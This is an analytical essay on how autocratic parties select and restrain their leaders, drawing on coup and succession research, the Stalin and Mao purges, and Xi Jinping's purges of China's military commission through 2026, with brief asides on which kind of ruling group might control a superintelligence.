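Few modern dictatorships have a king's law of succession, but many have a constitution or party statute that sets who takes over. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein argue that such a rule protects the dictator, even though it could also govern his own removal. Officials with good prospects under the rule have more to gain by waiting than by plotting, so anyone planning a coup finds it harder to recruit them. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites their finding that coups account for about a third of exits from office in autocracies, more than any other cause.

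Using several statistical models, Frantz and Stein found that dictators with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. One of the methods, instrumental variables, relies on a factor that affects whether a regime adopts a rule but has no other effect on coups. If coups still fall when that factor makes rules more common, the rules are more likely to be the cause. However, it is always hard to prove that the factor has no other effect.

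Sharman thinks cause and effect may be reversed, so that only a ruler who is already safe dares to name a successor. He used machine learning to estimate coup risk in about 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, and found that dictatorships were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. He also points out that naming one successor disappoints everyone else. Robert Mugabe fell in Zimbabwe after it became clear that he wanted his wife to succeed him, which left a rival with no peaceful way to power. Mexico's ruling party avoided this problem for decades. The president picked his own successor from the cabinet but kept three or four ministers hoping until the last moment, and power changed hands peacefully 11 times between 1934 and 2000.

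Both accounts could be partly right, since a rule might protect rulers and still appeal mainly to those who need it least. A rule that officials trust changes which talents are useful. An ambitious official no longer needs to be good at organising a coup, but he needs to wait, stay in favour and avoid scandal.

Having a ruling party doesn't guarantee a rule for succession. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that constitutional rules matter more for peaceful succession than either parties or heredity. Her related paper, "Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes", uses a global data set of successions from 1946 to 2015, according to an abstract published by the New Economic School. In that data set, hereditary successions were extremely rare, and having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful handover.

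### Appointment by a dictator

In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin model a dictator's choice of deputy as a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A competent deputy is more useful, but he is also better at judging when a plot against the dictator would succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows how a minister's skill at judging plots can endanger his ruler. Suppose a minister gets 4 for staying loyal, 10 for joining a plot that succeeds and nothing for joining one that fails. A quarter of plots have a 90 percent chance of success, and the rest have a 10 percent chance. A dull minister can't tell them apart, so he gives every plot a 30 percent chance, which makes joining worth 3, and he stays loyal. A sharp minister recognizes the strong plots and joins only those, because they are worth 9 to him. If a plotter approaches each minister once, the sharp minister's ruler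 has a 22.5 percent chance of losing power, while the dull minister's ruler faces no risk.

Weak dictators have the most reason to choose the dull minister, because plots against them are more likely to succeed. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 column in The Moscow Times, one of the model's creators calls it a "toy model", useful for seeing roughly how things work but poor for precise forecasts. Gehlbach considers it the first model of this trade-off in autocracies and is working with two colleagues on a version in which the deputy can try to replace the dictator.

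*Last step to the throne*, a mathematical model of rulers and heirs, suggests that conflict between them is most likely in the middle of their relationship. The ruler tolerates the heir less as the heir grows stronger, but has less reason to replace the heir when the ruler is near the end of his life. Mao's treatment of his deputies fits the model's premise that rulers fear their heirs. Liu Shaoqi, who died in prison, and Lin Biao, who died in a plane crash, were both his designated successors. Prospect describes that position as one of the most dangerous jobs in China in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

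Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, argues in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) that Mao protected himself in his last years by promoting people who couldn't threaten him. Some were veterans of an army whose commander had broken with Mao in the 1930s, and he could hold that history against them at any time. Others were radicals with little support beyond Mao's. One of these radicals, Wang Hongwen, had worked in the security office of a Shanghai cotton mill before the Cultural Revolution and became a vice-chairman of the party in 1973. He was arrested within a month of Mao's death.

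This kind of selection screens out people with a following, a record of independence or obvious ambition. It probably removes some dangerous men, since open self-promotion is a sign of narcissism. But it doesn't favour kindness, and a callous man who can act harmless has an advantage over a decent man who argues. Anwar Sadat of Egypt was known as Nasser's yes-man when Nasser made him vice president in 1969. His colleagues accepted him as president the next year partly because they expected to control him, and in May 1971 he had them arrested. Sadat wasn't a monster, but they could have accepted someone much worse for the same reason.

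Weak colleagues also make the next leader's character matter more, because they may be unable to stop whoever wins power. However, *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that ageing leaders' efforts to manage the succession leave a temporary check on the leaders who follow.

### Careers judged by colleagues

A party official typically spends decades working for other officials before he can lead them. He needs patrons, so he has to be useful and avoid making enemies who could block him later. Someone who can't control his temper or keep a secret will probably fail early. By the time an official is a candidate for the top job, his colleagues have seen far more of him than voters see of a politician or soldiers see of a general who leads a coup.

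That should make a veto effective, but only if colleagues want to use it. In his last political notes, dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered too much power and was too rude to be general secretary, and suggested removing him. Senior party leaders discussed the warning in 1924, after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin on. Zinoviev and Kamenev had known Stalin for years and had the power to remove him, but they supported him because they feared Trotsky more. Stalin later had both of them shot.

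Carson uses the same rise to argue that Stalin's traits helped him exploit Soviet institutions. The party had elections and rules about offices, but Stalin's office gave him control over appointments, so he could promote many of the people who were supposed to judge him. When candidates can choose their colleagues in this way, a long career among them is a much weaker test.

Joseph Torigian, a historian of Soviet and Chinese politics, doubts that votes decide much even when the colleagues are independent. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), he argues that personal prestige, compromising material, manipulation of party rules and control of soldiers and secret police decided the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, and that promises about policy mattered much less.

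In June 1953, officers led by Marshal Zhukov arrested Beria at a meeting of the party's top committee, and the party expelled him afterwards. Four years later, most of that committee voted to remove Khrushchev, but he refused to go. Zhukov, by then defence minister, backed him, and military planes brought members of the larger Central Committee to Moscow to overrule the vote. At their meeting, Zhukov described execution lists that Khrushchev's opponents had signed under Stalin. Khrushchev had also taken part in the terror, but his allies controlled the files.

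Torigian finds a similar pattern in China. Hua Guofeng, Mao's last chosen successor, and his allies had Mao's widow and three of her associates arrested in October 1976 without first holding a vote. Deng Xiaoping then displaced Hua. Torigian thinks Deng won through his standing as an old revolutionary and his ties to the army. He thinks the two men differed less over policy than the usual explanation implies, which is that their colleagues preferred Deng's economic reforms.

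If he is right, a party career decides who reaches the final struggle for leadership, which can resemble a coup. Even if earlier promotions had no connection with dark traits, a correlation of 0.3 between those traits and success in a final struggle among ten men would leave the winner about 0.46 standard deviations above the mean on those traits, about half the increase from an open contest among 1,000.

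But the most feared man doesn't always win such a struggle. Beria lost partly because his colleagues were afraid of him and used force to block him. Khrushchev's side also assembled the Central Committee, which suggests that they valued a formal vote even with the army's support. Torigian's cases show that party rules alone don't settle a succession, but colleagues' opinions can still matter.

### Milder people or more patient ones

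A party probably filters out reckless and openly cruel people, but it is less clear whether it filters out callous people who can control themselves.

Longer observation helps only if contenders show signs of the trait. If half of those above two standard deviations hide it perfectly, the chance of choosing someone above that level is still at least the 7.5 percent in the earlier example, even if colleagues watch for thirty years and catch all the others. A man who hides the trait this well might keep hiding it for as long as his colleagues could remove him, and stop once he had an AI that obeyed him alone.

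Decades of compromise may still have a modest benefit, since they might make some officials more considerate, and those who find compromise unbearable may leave. But an official who is waiting to settle scores also needs patience, and a party's promotion records don't show which officials are considerate and which are waiting for revenge.

There is very little direct evidence on how rulers' personalities differ by their route to power. The rulers discussed so far include bad ones from every route: Mao and Pol Pot won civil wars, Amin led a coup, Kim Jong-il was his father's choice, and Stalin rose through a party. But the kinder autocrats whom Althaus and Baumann name took routes that were almost as varied. Atatürk came to power through war, Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, an emperor adopted Marcus Aurelius as his heir, and Gorbachev had a conventional party career. None of these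 routes reliably blocks bad people or good ones, and a list of famous names can't show how often each kind gets through.

The Colorado psychologists' ratings of three dictators are the only scores that allow even a crude comparison. Kim Jong-il, who inherited power, scored no lower for sadism than Saddam, who rose through a party that had taken power in a coup, or Hitler, who led a mass party. The ratings show no sign that inheritance produces milder rulers, but Kim's is the least reliable of the three.

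## How far a party restrains its leader

None of the routes to power reliably keeps bad people out, so a lot depends on how far a party can restrain a bad leader. The less it restrains its leaders, the more the country's fortunes should vary from one leader to the next. Researchers can look for this variation in yearly data on outcomes such as economic growth, war and repression.

### When a leader dies in office

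Comparing economic growth under different leaders doesn't show how the leaders affected it, because growth also affects who holds power. Voters are more likely to keep a leader during a boom, and high growth makes coups less likely. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident. The timing of these deaths is largely unrelated to the economy, so if growth changes unusually after them, the change of leader is probably the reason.

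They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, since an assassin may be reacting to events in the country. They had usable growth figures for 57 of the other 77. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They checked whether growth changed by more than it normally does in that country, in either direction, because growth should fall after the death of a good leader and rise after the death of a bad one.

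The variance of the changes in growth was 31 percent larger than it would be if leaders made no difference. If each leader's quality is unrelated to the next leader's, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

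The effect came mainly from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats it was 2.1 points a year, which would make a country about 23 percent richer after a decade. Jones and Olken detected no effect among 22 democratic leaders, although they could have missed a modest one in such a small group. They then divided the autocracies by whether they had political parties. The table gives the probability of changes at least as large as those observed if leaders made no difference.

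| | No parties | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who died | 9 | 15 |
| Leaving out the year of death | 0.001 | 0.602 |
| Leaving out one more year | 0.002 | 0.280 |
| Leaving out two more years | 0.010 | 0.185 |

Jones and Olken found that leaders without parties clearly affected growth, but they detected no effect from leaders with parties. Effects were also much stronger among autocrats without a legislature. Effects may also have been larger among autocrats who seized power than among those who came to office in other ways, but the size of the difference varied between the two statistical tests.

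These results support the idea that parties restrain leaders, but less strongly than they appear to in the table. A clear effect in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially with only 24 deaths across both. By a rough calculation from the table's probabilities, the gap between the groups is about 2.6 standard errors with the shortest delay, which is fairly convincing, but only 1.3 with the longest.

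Having a ruling party is also a poor measure of restraint. Two of Jones and Olken's most dramatic examples come from one-party communist states. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Both men led ruling parties that seem to have done little to keep them from ruining the economy. The list of deaths includes no Soviet or North Korean leader, so the study can't show what difference Stalin or Kim Il-sung made.

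A party can also make leaders look unimportant without restraining any of them. In the model that Jones and Olken use, the extra variance from a change of leader is proportional to θ²(1 − ρ), where θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The extra variance falls to a quarter if a party halves θ by restraining its leaders, but also if it leaves them entirely free and chooses successors so similar that ρ rises from 0 to 0.75. The growth figures would look the same in both cases. The difference would matter a great deal with a superintelligence, because colleagues who restrain a leader might stop a terrible order, while a party that always promotes the same sort of man would probably get the same order whoever led it.

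### Why nobody can grade a particular leader

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated how much each national leader contributed to economic growth, and how precise each estimate was. Few leaders had an effect that they could distinguish from chance, and many of those who did were surprises. They found average growth during a leader's time in office "largely useless" as a measure of the leader's contribution. Leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have a statistically significant effect than leaders in democracies.

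Growth varies so much from year to year that a leader's contribution is hard to distinguish from luck. In the countries that Jones and Olken studied, annual growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Over ten years in office, the error in a leader's average is therefore about 1.9 points (6 divided by the square root of 10), nearly as large as the 2.1 points that a rather good autocrat would add. He would have to rule for about 33 years before his contribution was twice the error, even if each year's luck were independent of the last.

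In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings accept that Jones and Olken showed that leaders matter in general, but object that we can learn little from this about any particular leader. The finding that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a significant effect on growth weakens the claim that institutions explain the difference between autocracies and democracies. It also makes it harder to use growth to judge whether the party held back a particular general secretary.

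### Who starts wars, and who loses them

Growth is an indirect measure of what a ruler does to people. The decision to start a war is a more direct measure because leaders make it themselves. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that their test could easily have missed such a change. Comparisons between types of regime give a clearer result.

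In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) argues that regime insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader accountable for his foreign policy. She classifies regimes by whether anyone can remove the leader and whether the people in charge are civilians or soldiers. She calls a regime a "machine" if a civilian leader answers to other civilians, and a "junta" if an officer answers to other officers. Leaders whom nobody can remove are "bosses" if civilians and "strongmen" if soldiers.

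Weeks developed the argument in a 2014 book, which Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) review in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Her data for 1945 to 2000 cover 627 country-years of machines, 294 of juntas, 548 of bosses and 584 of strongmen. Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to start military disputes than machines or democracies, which didn't differ from each other. Juntas also started more disputes than machines.

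*Why Putin is Losing*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports Weeks's finding that personalist dictators lost 56 to 73 percent of the wars they started between 1921 and 2007. Democracies, and autocracies in which other members of the elite constrained the leader, lost 26 to 28 percent.

These are the best figures in favour of party restraint, but they mostly show that colleagues make a leader wary of losing a war. Leaders of machines often lose office after a defeat, whereas bosses and strongmen usually survive one. A politburo that would punish its general secretary for a lost war might be happy with a war he won. If an aligned superintelligence made victory nearly certain, those colleagues would have much less reason to object.

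PRIO, like Herd, blames dictators' bad decisions on flattering advisers. An aligned superintelligence would also make up for these advisers. If it told a ruler the truth, it might stop him from starting wars he would lose. But if he started as many wars as before and began winning them, everyone else would be worse off.

The reviewers raise other doubts. Alex Weisiger suggests that communist leaders may have avoided risky wars because they believed that history was on their side anyway. Communist states account for more than 60 percent of the machine years (387 of 627), but his preliminary analysis didn't support this explanation. The evidence on juntas is thinner. They lost three of the eight wars that Weeks counts, but Japan fought four of the eight in the 1930s and 1940s, and counting its defeats differently would make juntas look about as bad as personalist regimes.

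Colleagues can also push a leader into a war. In the reviews by Reiter and colleagues, H. E. Goemans discusses General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the Argentine junta when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. The head of the navy, Jorge Anaya, had backed Galtieri's rise on condition that he act on the islands, and Goemans thinks Galtieri feared that members of the junta would overthrow him if he didn't. He had reason to worry, since by Goemans's count about three-quarters of South American leaders who lost office irregularly between 1945 and 1982 faced exile, prison or worse. About a tenth of those who left by regular means were punished at all. A leader who expects to fall anyway may gamble on winning a war, because defeat would leave him little worse off.

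Another reviewer, Alexander Downes, notes that Weeks assumes civilians control the army in party states of the "machine" type. If they don't, the generals may threaten to remove a leader who is too cautious, while his civilian colleagues threaten to remove one who is too reckless. A leader who answers to others does more of what they want, so the hopeful reading of her results depends on the ruling group wanting peace.

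### Personal power and repression

Most victims of dictators have been their own subjects. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues measured personalism on a scale rather than simply sorting regimes into types. They found that repression increases, and respect for human rights declines, as power becomes more concentrated in the leader. This is probably the most relevant statistical result for a party in control of a superintelligence, because it concerns what happens to people at home when colleagues can no longer restrain the leader.

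Concentrating power could plausibly make a leader more repressive, because a leader who no longer shares control of the police needs nobody's agreement to use them. But repression can also be the way he concentrates power, since arresting rivals and disloyal officers does both. The measures may also overlap. One item in the eight-item index of personalism described earlier is whether the leader imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. If Frantz and colleagues' measure includes something similar, part of the relationship exists by definition, although one item out of eight is unlikely to account for all of it.

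None of this research shows how restraint works inside a committee or how a leader removes it. Two of the worst failures of restraint happened in communist parties whose rules gave a committee authority over the leader.

### The Central Committee in 1937 and 1938

Under the Soviet party's rules, the Central Committee chose the general secretary and could dismiss him. The 1934 party congress elected 139 full and candidate members to the committee. In a 1956 speech to the party, Khrushchev said that the police had arrested and shot 98 of them, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Khrushchev had reasons to put all the blame on Stalin, but historians broadly accept the figure.

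Stalin secured the police first. In September 1936, while on holiday in Sochi, he telegraphed the Politburo to demand that Nikolai Yezhov take over the political police. The Politburo complied the next day. From then on, the man who ordered the arrests reported to Stalin, regardless of who was supposed to supervise him under the party's rules.

The committee went on meeting and voting. In February and March 1937 it considered the cases of Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov, two old leaders who were still candidate members. Some members assigned to the question wanted them tried and shot, and others wanted a trial without the death penalty, but nobody proposed to clear them. The committee accepted Stalin's suggestion to expel them and leave the police to investigate. In May, members received voting slips on whether to expel Marshal Tukhachevsky and others, and returned them marked in favour.

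A few people did object at the next meeting, in June, according to later accounts. The health minister, Grigory Kaminsky, criticised the arrests, and Osip Pyatnitsky, a senior party official, opposed giving the police more powers. The police arrested both men within weeks and shot them in 1938.

A large majority of the committee would have been better off if it had stopped Stalin early, but each member may have had reason to keep quiet. Suppose each round of arrests took five of the 139 members. Someone who kept quiet had about a 4 percent chance of being arrested in the first round, and about an 11 percent chance once only 44 members were left. Someone who objected alone could expect to be next. Silence was therefore safer in every round, yet twenty rounds would be enough to remove 98 people. The rounds are hypothetical, and the real arrests didn't come in equal groups, but the example shows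 how people who can each see the danger may still vote to remove their colleagues a few at a time.

This goes further than Svolik's model, in which allies let a ruler's early power grabs pass because they can't tell what he is doing. By the summer of 1937 committee members could see what was happening, but their votes could no longer restrain their leader because the committee no longer controlled anyone with a gun.

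### Lushan, 1959

Mao defeated his critics with much less violence. In July 1959 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party met at Lushan. They originally meant to correct the excesses of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country and organise the peasants into huge communes within a few years. Many of the leaders knew that parts of the country were already short of food.

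On 14 July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter. Peng praised the campaign's achievements, then criticised its waste and the exaggerated reports of its success. Mao distributed copies to the whole meeting. Several people then spoke in Peng's support, including the army's chief of staff, Huang Kecheng, and a deputy foreign minister, Zhang Wentian.

Mao answered on 23 July. He told the meeting that if the government deserved to fall, he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants to overthrow it, and that if the army wouldn't follow him he would raise another. This turned an argument about steel and grain into a choice between Mao and Peng. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Zhou Enlai, the premier, sided with Mao. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng and his supporters as an anti-party clique, and soon afterwards Lin Biao took over the defence ministry.

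Peng sat on the Politburo, ran the defence ministry and had his own following in the army. By Meng's reasoning, such access to the state should have made him a check on Mao. But he wrote his letter alone, apparently without planning to use the army or organise a vote, and Mao treated him as if he had done both.

The meeting at Lushan helped Mao more than his colleagues, because it showed him who agreed with Peng. Regular meetings are supposed to help a leader's colleagues by letting them see when he breaks the rules. Many of those who gave in to Mao had publicly supported the Great Leap, so they would share the blame if the party admitted the policy had failed. They may also have doubted that the party could survive a break with its founder. Fear of execution doesn't explain why they gave in, because Mao had nobody shot there.

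The decision made the policy worse. The party launched a campaign against "right opportunists" that reached more than three million people, and local officials learned that reporting a shortage was dangerous. The famine was at its worst in 1960. The leadership began to retreat late that year, and at a large party conference in early 1962 Mao accepted some of the blame. His colleagues eventually got the policy changed, but by then tens of millions of people had probably died.

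### When Mao's colleagues said no

Three years before Lushan, many of the same people had restrained Mao. At a Politburo meeting in April 1956, he proposed adding two billion yuan to that year's construction budget. Most of those who spoke opposed him, because the economy was already short of materials. According to the later recollections of Hu Qiaomu, one of Mao's secretaries, Zhou then went to Mao and told him that as premier he couldn't in good conscience agree. Mao was angry and soon left Beijing. The planners made cuts anyway, and in June the party newspaper published an editorial against rushing ahead.

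The party restrained Mao in 1956 but failed to in 1959. Neither his character nor the party's formal rules can explain the difference, since the leader and the party were the same in both years. In 1956 the officials who ran the economy agreed with one another, and their consent mattered because they had to carry out the plan. Their dispute with Mao was also over a budget. By 1959 Mao had staked his reputation on the Great Leap, so any serious criticism of it was also criticism of him.

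Their success lasted less than two years. In January 1958 Mao attacked those who had opposed "rash advance". Zhou criticised himself repeatedly and offered to resign, and the leadership lined up behind the Great Leap that spring. Mao's colleagues had been right to object in 1956, but after apologising for it they were in a poor position to object again.

Reiter and colleagues include a more lasting example, North Vietnam's leaders, who consulted widely during the Vietnam War. Weisiger finds it convincing that their responsibility to a broader group largely explains their effective strategy. But they all wanted to win the war, so the example is weaker evidence that colleagues could have stopped a leader from doing something terrible.

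### Averages and extremes

When a party loses control of its leader, comparisons between regimes count the harm he does under personalist rule, not party rule. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's interview *Jessica Weeks*, Weeks gives the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as examples of machines, and Stalin and Mao as examples of leaders without checks. That is a sensible way to compare restrained leaders with unrestrained ones, but leaving this harm out of the party's record is a flaw that matters more here than in ordinary political science.

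Someone deciding whether to trust a party with a superintelligence needs to know how often parties lose control of their leaders, as well as how they behave while they have it. If Stalin was dominant from 1934 until he died in 1953, he accounts for about a quarter of the Soviet party's 74 years in power. Suppose a restrained leader does one unit of harm a year and an unrestrained one does ten. In the statistics, machines would then average one and bosses ten. A party with the Soviet record would average 3.25, which is much less harm than under permanent one-man rule but more than three times the figure for machines.

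The evidence suggests that as long as a leader still needs his colleagues, they make him less likely, on average, to start wars, especially ones he would lose, and probably less repressive at home. There is much less evidence that a party makes its leaders govern better. Jones and Olken found that growth didn't rise or fall on average when leaders died. If parties do reduce a leader's influence on growth, they presumably hold back good leaders as well as bad ones.

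The evidence that a party restrains its leader from extreme acts is weak. The leaders a party most needs to stop are also the most likely to take over its police or force its members to choose sides, as Stalin and Mao did. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and a party may stop some would-be Stalins before they get that far, in which case they wouldn't appear in a list of disasters. But neither the Soviet nor the Chinese party stopped its leader when doing so would have saved the most lives. In both, collective rule became stronger again only after the leader died.

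## China as the present test case

After Mao died in 1976, his surviving colleagues tried to prevent any later leader from becoming as powerful. Their arrangements lasted, with many exceptions, until Xi Jinping began to remove them. China is therefore the best current test of whether collective party rule can survive a leader who works to end it. It is also the authoritarian state with the strongest AI industry. The Colorado questionnaires and Nai and Toros's survey don't cover Xi, so they can't show what part his character plays.

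### The rules after Mao

In *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), the political scientist Susan Shirk lists the main changes Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues made: fixed terms of office, term limits, a mandatory retirement age, regular meetings of party bodies and more authority for government agencies. The 1982 state constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms.

The rules had gaps from the start. China's presidency is largely ceremonial. Power comes mainly from two other posts, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The constitution put no term limit on either. The retirement age for top leaders was only a custom. In 1997 the cutoff was 70, and Qiao Shi, a rival of the general secretary Jiang Zemin, had to retire, but Jiang stayed on at 71. From 2002, Politburo members stepped down if they were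 68 or older at a party congress.

Deng didn't feel bound by the new arrangements either. He was never general secretary, but he and other party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. He also chose Hu Jintao as Jiang's eventual successor about ten years in advance. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept the military commission until 2004. The only complete and orderly handover so far was in 2012, when Hu Jintao gave up both posts to Xi on schedule.

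Many scholars still thought the norms had force. Andrew Nathan argued that power passed peacefully to Hu Jintao partly because the party had norms of succession and promoted officials more on merit and less on faction. Cheng Li argued in Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016) that some of the party's new institutions were "much more extensive" than outsiders recognised. *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, which summarises both men's work, argues that elite politics in the party never became institutionalised.

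Events since 2016 favour the sceptics. Jiang and Hu may have kept to the norms mainly because each had powerful elders or a powerful predecessor watching him. By 2012 Deng's generation was nearly all dead. This explanation fits Meng's finding that leaders accept constraints when they have strong rivals.

### How the limits gave way

Shortly before the 2017 party congress, Shirk warned in *Xi Jinping's U-turn to Personalistic Rule* that China might return to Mao's style of government. The congress wrote Xi's name and doctrine into the party constitution and promoted no obvious successor. Sun Zhengcai, whom many observers had considered a possible successor, had lost his post that July and later received a life sentence for bribery.

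In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The change gave Xi no new powers, but every official could infer from it that he probably meant to stay. Everyone could see the change, so it doesn't fit Svolik's model of ambiguous early power grabs.

Xi's colleagues may have wanted him to have more power. The interviewer in The Diplomat's *Carl Minzner on China's Post-Reform Era* (2018) suggested that the turn away from reform began under Hu and might reflect a party-wide consensus. If so, party leaders gave Xi more power because they thought the country needed firmer leadership, and some may have expected to take that power back later. Nobody outside the leadership knows how many of them thought this.

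Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022, when he was 69. At that month's party congress, other leaders also stayed past the customary retirement age or left before reaching it. General Zhang Youxia stayed in the Politburo at 72, while Premier Li Keqiang and another senior leader, Wang Yang, left at 67. Officials could no longer predict who would have to retire, so keeping the leader's favour became more useful than waiting their turn. By Frantz and Stein's reasoning, this should also have made Xi less safe, because officials have more reason to plot when they have no reason to wait.

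### The military commission in 2025 and 2026

The party appointed seven members to the Central Military Commission in 2022. By late November 2026 only two remained.

| Member | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Investigation in January 2026, expulsion in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expulsion in October 2025 |
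| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Dismissal in October 2023, suspended death sentence in May 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspension in November 2024, expulsion in October 2025 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Investigation in January 2026, expulsion in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman, and a Politburo member since October 2026 |

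Zhang Youxia's fall is the most informative case. He was one of the few senior officers with combat experience, and his father had fought alongside Xi's father in the civil war. By Meng's reasoning, Zhang, like Peng Dehuai in 1959, should have been a strong check on the leader.

The steps against Zhang Youxia followed the party's procedures. The defence ministry announced the investigation on 24 January 2026. China has separate party and state military commissions with almost the same members, as Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* explains. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu Zhenli from the state commission, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved the commission's reports on the two men and expelled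 them from the party, the state news agency Xinhua announced in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). When the commission submitted those reports, its only active members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the army's chief investigator.

The Central Committee then had to confirm the decision. The party constitution requires a two-thirds vote to expel a committee member, so any 55 of the 162 full members at the October meeting could have blocked an expulsion. They confirmed 33 expulsions that the Politburo had already decided. The full Chinese communiqué, which the army's news site 中国军网 published as *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), gives no vote count.

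The leadership accused Zhang of disloyalty, forming cliques and taking bribes. *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* (2026) reports that analysts found the political charges unusually explicit. If Zhang was organising against Xi, then Xi's rule was still what Svolik calls contested at the start of 2026. If he wasn't, Xi could bring down the country's most senior general on suspicion alone, as an established autocrat can. Either way, the person best placed to lead a coup is gone, and the officer who replaced him made his career in political and disciplinary work.

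The purge has reached well beyond the army. *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that 279 of the 376 full and alternate Central Committee members named in 2022 attended the October meeting. The absence rate, 25.8 percent, was the highest since Mao, and many of those absent had fallen in purges. On 24 November the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). He is the fourth to fall of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022. In *Another Politburo member goes down*, the newsletter author Bishop (2026) wrote, "We have no idea what got him in trouble."

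This is still much milder than Stalin's purge of the Central Committee. China's leaders mostly send their fallen colleagues to prison. The harshest recent punishments Beijing has announced for military leaders are the suspended death sentences for Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, his predecessor as defence minister. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported both sentences in *Колишніх топ-генералів Китаю виключили з партії* (2026). Courts usually reduce such sentences to life imprisonment after two years.

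Loyalty doesn't seem to offer much protection. Khaama Press' *China's Record Party Purge*, an opinion article, cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that many generals Xi personally promoted have also been purged. Torigian told KPBS, in *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), that recent victims looked "on paper" like people Xi would appreciate. Xi may be strong enough to discard anyone, unable to tell which of his appointees he can trust, or both. Mao treated his deputies similarly.

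### Choosing the people who choose the leader

The next party congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027. It will elect a new Central Committee, which formally elects the Politburo and the general secretary. Reuters reports that analysts widely expect Xi to get another five-year term. He would be 74 at the congress and 79 at the end of the term.

According to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026), 38 electoral units will choose 2,360 delegates by the end of June 2027, with over 15 percent more candidates than seats. At least about 13 percent of the candidates would therefore lose. This allows some competition, but party officials screen the candidates first. *中共中央部署二十一大代表选举工作*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, describes a political veto over anyone who falls short of the party's standards. One standard is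 the "two upholds", a slogan that calls on members to uphold Xi's position as the party's core and the authority of the central leadership.

Xi also chaired the meetings that approved the election instructions, according to Xinhua's *What to know about election of delegates to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026). The congress therefore has the same weakness as the Soviet party bodies that Stalin filled with his own appointees.

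The congress could still provide useful evidence. Xi might promote a younger successor to the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-man body at the top of the party, or fill the military commission with generals who have followings of their own. Either would give other people more power to resist him. Whether Zhang Shengmin retires will be another small test. Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained* gives his birth year as 1958, so he would have to step down under the old custom on retirement age.

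### One man's regime or still a party's

Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law and politics, describes China in *China's Age of Counterreform* (2024) as "steadily pivoting back toward personalistic one-man rule". Shirk (2018) and Egorov and Sonin (2024) take much the same view.

The eight-item index of Escribà-Folch and Timoneda gives a rough check. Xi probably meets at least four of its criteria. High office depends heavily on loyalty to him, he seems to control appointments to the Politburo, he commands the security forces, and he has removed senior officers and promoted others in their place. He likely also meets the criterion of jailing officers without a fair trial, since Chinese military courts try such cases in secret. But he didn't found a new party, and he has no known private army outside the regular chain of command. Outsiders can't judge whether the Politburo is a rubber stamp,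 because it doesn't publish its debates. The public learned how Zhou Enlai resisted Mao's budget in 1956 only from much later recollections, and similar resistance could be happening now.

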